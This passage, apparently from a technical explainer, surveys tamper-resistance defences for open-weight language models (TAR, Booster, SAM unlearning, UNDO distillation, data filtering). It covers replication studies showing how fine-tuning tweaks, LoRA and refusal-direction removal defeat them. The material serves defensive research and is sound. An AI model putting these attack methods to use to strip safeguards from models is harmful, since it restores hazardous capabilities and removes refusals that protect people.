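Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced one of the best-known defences of this kind, TAR (tampering attack resistance). It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps.
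2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Work out which small weight changes would make the copy less harmful.
4. Make those changes to the original weights, along with others that preserve general ability, and discard the copy.

In symbols, TAR tries to

minimise over θ: λ₁ × the average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, and L_TR is high when the fine-tuned copy is harmful. L_retain keeps the model good at harmless text and its activations on that text close to their original values. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two losses.

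Applying the copy's gradient to the original weights is an approximation. An exact gradient would account for how the starting weights affect the course of the attack, which is hard to compute, so TAR treats the attack's total weight change as fixed. Suppose a model has one weight, the attacker wants it to be 0, and each fine-tuning step halves its distance from 0. Four steps bring the weight to 0.5 if it starts at 8, and to 1 if it starts at 16. Under the approximation, moving the start by 8 would also move the end by 8, but the end moves by only 0.5, and the attacker starting from 16 needs just one more step to reach 0.5. Starting further away gives little protection when fine-tuning converges this smoothly, so the developer needs starting weights from which fine-tuning fails.

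The choice of L_TR also matters. When it rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker recovered in later steps. For unlearning, Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded uncertainty in the copy's predictions, which eventually worked at all 64 steps.

TAR's inner attacker differs from LAT's in more than what it changes:

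| | LAT | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Activations at chosen layers | Weights |
| Scope of each change | A separate shift for each prompt | One weight change for all prompts |
| Limit on the attacker | Length of the shift, ε | Number of steps, data and training method |
| What the developer minimises | Harm under the worst shift the search finds | Average harm over a sample of attacks |

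TAR minimises an average over sampled attacks, so an attack that is rare in the sample adds little to the loss even if it succeeds completely, and one that is missing adds nothing.

The original results were impressive. Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on it, usually of 500 steps. The table shows average scores on hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, and on the rest of MMLU.

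| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, no defence | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | General knowledge, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept most of the hazardous knowledge inaccessible, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. It was much less effective at preserving refusal. After fine-tuning, about 64% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

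Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style methods and some step sizes not used in its training. They expected later work to fix this easily, and showed that they could patch particular weaknesses. But a developer can only patch a weakness that someone has found, and open weights can't be recalled after release.

### Booster and sharpness-aware unlearning

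Simulating 64 steps takes a lot of computation. Booster, which Huang and colleagues designed after Vaccine, simulates only one. Let f(θ) be the ordinary safety-training loss and h(θ) the loss on harmful examples, which an attacker wants to lower. Booster tries to

minimise over θ: f(θ) + λ[h(θ) − h(θ − α∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖)]

The second h in the brackets is the harmful loss after a step of length α in the attacker's best direction. The bracketed term is the attacker's gain from that step, and λ sets how heavily that gain is penalised. For a small α, the gain is about α‖∇h(θ)‖, so Booster mainly shrinks the attacker's gradient at the starting weights.

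A small gradient at the start of fine-tuning is weak evidence of how the loss will change later. Suppose the harmful loss is 4 − a², and the weight a starts at 0.01. A step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.012, so the penalty is tiny. Ten such steps lower it by 1.02, or 85 times as much.

Sharpness-aware unlearning, from Fan and colleagues, is closer to LAT in form. It uses SAM, which trains a model to do well in spite of small weight changes, and its objective is

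minimise over θ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, of ℓ_f(θ + δ) + λℓ_r(θ)

ℓ_f is high when the model still knows the text it should forget, and ℓ_r is high when it has lost other abilities. The objective is the same as LAT's, except that δ is a change to the weights and ρ limits its length. As in Vaccine, the search takes a single gradient step, δ = ρ∇ℓ_f/‖∇ℓ_f‖. To a first approximation, this adds ρ‖∇ℓ_f‖ to the loss, which is much like Booster's penalty with a different gradient.

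Like ε for activations, the bound on δ leaves open what happens when weight changes exceed it. Fan and colleagues set this bound, ρ, to 0.01. If it applies to all the weights of a model with 7 billion of them, and the attacker's first step changes each weight by 0.00001, then the step has length 0.00001 × √7,000,000,000, or about 0.84, which is 84 times ρ. Relearning could therefore easily exceed the bound in its first step.

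SAM still slowed relearning in the experiments, so it probably flattens the loss over a wider region than the ball. But the training objective doesn't specify how wide that region is, and developers can't just raise ρ. At ρ = 0.1 the weight changes interfered with unlearning, while at ρ = 0.001 they gave little protection.

The direction of the weight changes used in training also matters. After three passes of fine-tuning on 20 examples of forgotten biology, the model trained with SAM scored 41% and one trained with random weight changes scored 58%, compared with 63% for plain unlearning. Training with either kind of weight change also protected the model against adversarial prompts, though robustness to weight changes does not guarantee robustness to attacks on the input, or vice versa.

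Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, attacked small models that had unlearned either Korean or multiplication and division. SAM and representation noising, the defence from Rosati and colleagues, were both noticeably less effective after 500 steps of relearning than after 40.

### Repeating the tests

Some of the reported protection disappeared when other researchers repeated the original attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the released TAR and representation noising models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using only the kinds of attack that each defence was claimed to resist.

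Chance alone made a large difference to the results. The original code for representation noising always presented the attacker's data in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. For two of the three step sizes, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR. The original paper had reported that two of these failed and one partly succeeded, scoring about 45% on the biology test. When repeated, the best run of each attack scored over 60%, close to the original model's score. An attacker can run fine-tuning five times and keep the best result, so the best run is a better guide to security than the average.

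Small changes to the training procedure made the attack on TAR more reliable. In the original attacks, the first few steps produced huge gradients and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspected that these steps damaged the model too badly for the attack to recover. When they made the early steps gentler, the loss fell smoothly towards zero and the model regained the knowledge. TAR had apparently found starting weights from which fine-tuning failed only if the early steps were too aggressive.

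Averaging results across attacks had also hidden a known weakness. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined included 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology data. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. An attacker needs only one attack that works, but the average can stay low even when some succeed. If 26 attacks end at 27% and two reach 65%, for example, the average is still below 30%.

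Further tests showed that much of the hazardous knowledge had never been removed. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the standard biology test, but the same weights scored over 45% when the questions were asked in the model's usual chat format and a person or another model read its answers. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning it on text from the set that TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored most of its hazardous knowledge. Similarly, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid much of the protection from representation noising.

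Qi and colleagues compare a sensible safety claim to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe, which may certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a model would specify the training methods, data and number of steps it withstands, and include the worst result within those limits. This would help a vendor that controls its customers' fine-tuning, because it can enforce the limits. It would help less with open weights, where attackers choose how and for how long to train.

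### Where the defences stood in 2026

By 2026, defences of this kind had made measurable progress against weak attacks but very little against strong ones. Hossain and colleagues tuned TAR and Booster for the weakened LoRA attack described earlier, then searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the tuned models. The table shows harmfulness scores after the weak attack.

| Defence and model | No defence | Tuned defence |
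|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

All of these scores were at least 0.82 after the full-strength attack. The weak attack ran for at most 64 steps, the same number that Tamirisa and colleagues simulated. The results are consistent with a defence that works against attacks similar to those it was designed for and fails against less similar ones, although the two attacks also differed in their share of harmful data.

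The released TAR model did somewhat better in the main comparison. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR themselves with its published settings, it reduced average harm after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not reduce it on two others.

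SEAM is instead designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It trains the model to have opposing gradients on harmful and harmless text, so a step that improves the model on one should make it worse on the other. An attacker can avoid this by changing the weights without following a gradient. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, removed refusal directions from the weights of defended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models, much as Arditi and colleagues had done with ordinary models. On one set of harmful requests, this raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR, compared with a rise from 13% to 85% without either defence.

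Those rates count a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. With a single version chosen in advance, the rates were 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR, so TAR offered real protection in that case. Kuo and colleagues then added the edit to the defences' training, which lowered success rates by 10–20%.

Removing a refusal direction from every layer's weights has the same effect as removing it from the activations. The results for SEAM therefore suggest that robustness to fine-tuning doesn't imply robustness to activation changes either, at least when those changes are unbounded. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete definition of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can alter its prompts or activations more easily than its weights. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues found that defences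 designed for one stage of the fine-tuning process rarely worked against attacks at another. They list developing a defence that works across training configurations as an open problem.

### The same function with different weights

Even good behaviour under every possible activation shift can't guarantee resistance to fine-tuning, because two models can give the same output for every input but respond differently to the same training. Gradient descent acts on a model's weights, and changes its outputs only through them.

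Suppose a model must answer three questions whose correct answers are 5, −3 and 4. For question i, the upstream part produces an activation vᵢ, and the downstream part multiplies it by a single weight u. If u is 0, the model outputs 0 for every question, whatever the values of vᵢ. Adding a shift δ to the activation doesn't change the output, since 0 × (vᵢ + δ) is still 0, so the model has perfect activation robustness for any ε.

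An attacker trains the model on the first question only, using the loss ½(uv₁ − 5)² and a step size of 0.02. The table compares three models that start with u = 0 and so behave identically before this training.

| Starting values of v | Output for question 1 after one step | Steps until that output reaches 2.5 | Outputs for the other questions at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −3, 4) | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 and 2 |
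| (0.1, −0.06, 0.08) | 0.001 | About 40 | −0.1 and 0.1 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.001 | About 40 | 0.2 and 0.2 |

The first model still stores all three answers but blocks them. One training step weakens the block, and the model gets halfway to all three, including two that the attacker never supplied. Similarly, a language model that has unlearned specialised biology can recover it after training on general text.

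The second model stores the same answers as the first at a fiftieth of the size. It looks as resistant to ordinary fine-tuning as the third, which stores no useful information about the last two questions. But an attacker can multiply the second model's v by 50 without changing its behaviour, because u is 0, and then relearn everything as fast as in the first model. Rescaling the third model's v would only give (5, 5, 5), which still has no useful information about those two questions. In this example, an ordinary fine-tuning attack gives similar results whether training is slow or the knowledge is missing, but only missing knowledge still protects the model when the attacker rescales v first.

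The general version uses a matrix J, which lists how much each output changes when each weight changes. If q is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the outputs, a small step of gradient descent changes the outputs by about

−ηJJᵀq

Two models that compute the same function have the same q, but J depends on the weights, so it can differ between them. Tests that use only the outputs can't measure J. Activation attacks show how the output responds to changes in the activations, which partly determines J, but not how it responds to changes in every weight.

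### Matched behaviour and relearning

Lee and colleagues tested this with real networks. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs.

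All three models now behaved like one that had never seen Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The model that had started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the English model. Experiments with arithmetic showed the same pattern. Since the models' outputs matched closely before relearning, the difference must have come mostly from the old weights.

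This suggests a defence in which a developer unlearns the unwanted knowledge in the usual way and then trains a fresh model to copy the result, a process called distillation. The fresh model never has the old weights, and it can learn little about the missing subject from the unlearned model's outputs. In most of the tests, this made relearning much slower. It worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly, because the fresh model copied what remained of the knowledge.

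Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights and repairing them:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

UNDO damages a model by mixing its weights with random noise N, whose strength is set by β. The mix depends on α, which ranges from 0, where the weights don't change, to 1, where only noise remains. The damaged model then learns to copy the outputs of the undamaged one. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took more training to repair. At the method's strongest, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation needed for that retraining.

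UNDO was less convincing at removing hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a larger model. It also slowed relearning in that model, but it lowered MMLU by 4.88 points on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspected they had done too little repair training, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that had unlearned particular training pictures. Accuracy on those pictures could return from about 50% to nearly 100% after training on the remaining pictures alone. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at about 50%. The distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning helped predict how well it resisted relearning. So did whether the two sets of weights were linearly connected, meaning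 that the model keeps working as its weights move in a straight line from one set to the other.

Distance itself probably doesn't protect the model, though. If we reorder the neurons in a layer and reorder the next layer's weights to match, the weights can move a long way without changing the model's outputs, and the new weights may not be linearly connected to the old ones. Ordinary fine-tuning applies the same update rule to every neuron, so the reordered model relearns at exactly the same speed as the original. A developer who used distance as the target could therefore get an excellent score without protecting the model at all. Distance is more informative when it comes from a process that destroys stored knowledge, such as adding heavy noise.

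*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a similar method that repeatedly blends a model's weights with random ones. The method is meant to produce a high condition number, which roughly means that training makes much faster progress in some directions than in others. Suppose the attacker's loss is ½(a² + 0.01b²). With a step size of 1, gradient descent brings a to 0 in one step but takes 69 steps to halve b. An optimiser that adjusts its step for each weight could bring both to 0 in one step. This kind of delay therefore depends on the attacker's optimiser, unlike any erasure of the stored knowledge.

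No such defence can make an attack require more resources than training a new model, because an attacker can always discard the released weights and do that instead. TAR's threat model excludes attackers who can use a significant fraction of the resources needed for the original training, but its usual 500-step attacks are far below that limit.

### Slowing the attacker or withholding the knowledge

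TAR, Booster and SAM are meant to increase the number of steps an attacker needs. Filtering the original training data increases the amount of information the attacker has to supply. An attacker with the open weights can always run more steps, but more steps on unrelated text won't recover facts the model never learned. This fits the results from O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models were unaffected by training on WikiText and resisted long training on the missing biology.

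Withholding knowledge suits hazardous facts because they are specific and often hard to guess. An attacker who wants to teach them to a model has to find reliable text first, and someone who already has that text needs the model less. The protection is still incomplete, because attackers can put a document into the prompt, and a capable model may work out some missing facts from ordinary science that no developer would want to remove. Filtering is also hard to do well. Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical at the scale of current training data, whereas their distillation method needs labels for only about 0.01% of the data.

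Filtering can't protect refusal in the same way, because an attacker doesn't have to teach a model any facts to make it comply. A developer can't withhold the ability to comply either, because a model has to follow instructions to be useful. Filtering can reduce the amount of dangerous information a model can give once it stops refusing, but it doesn't make refusal harder to remove.
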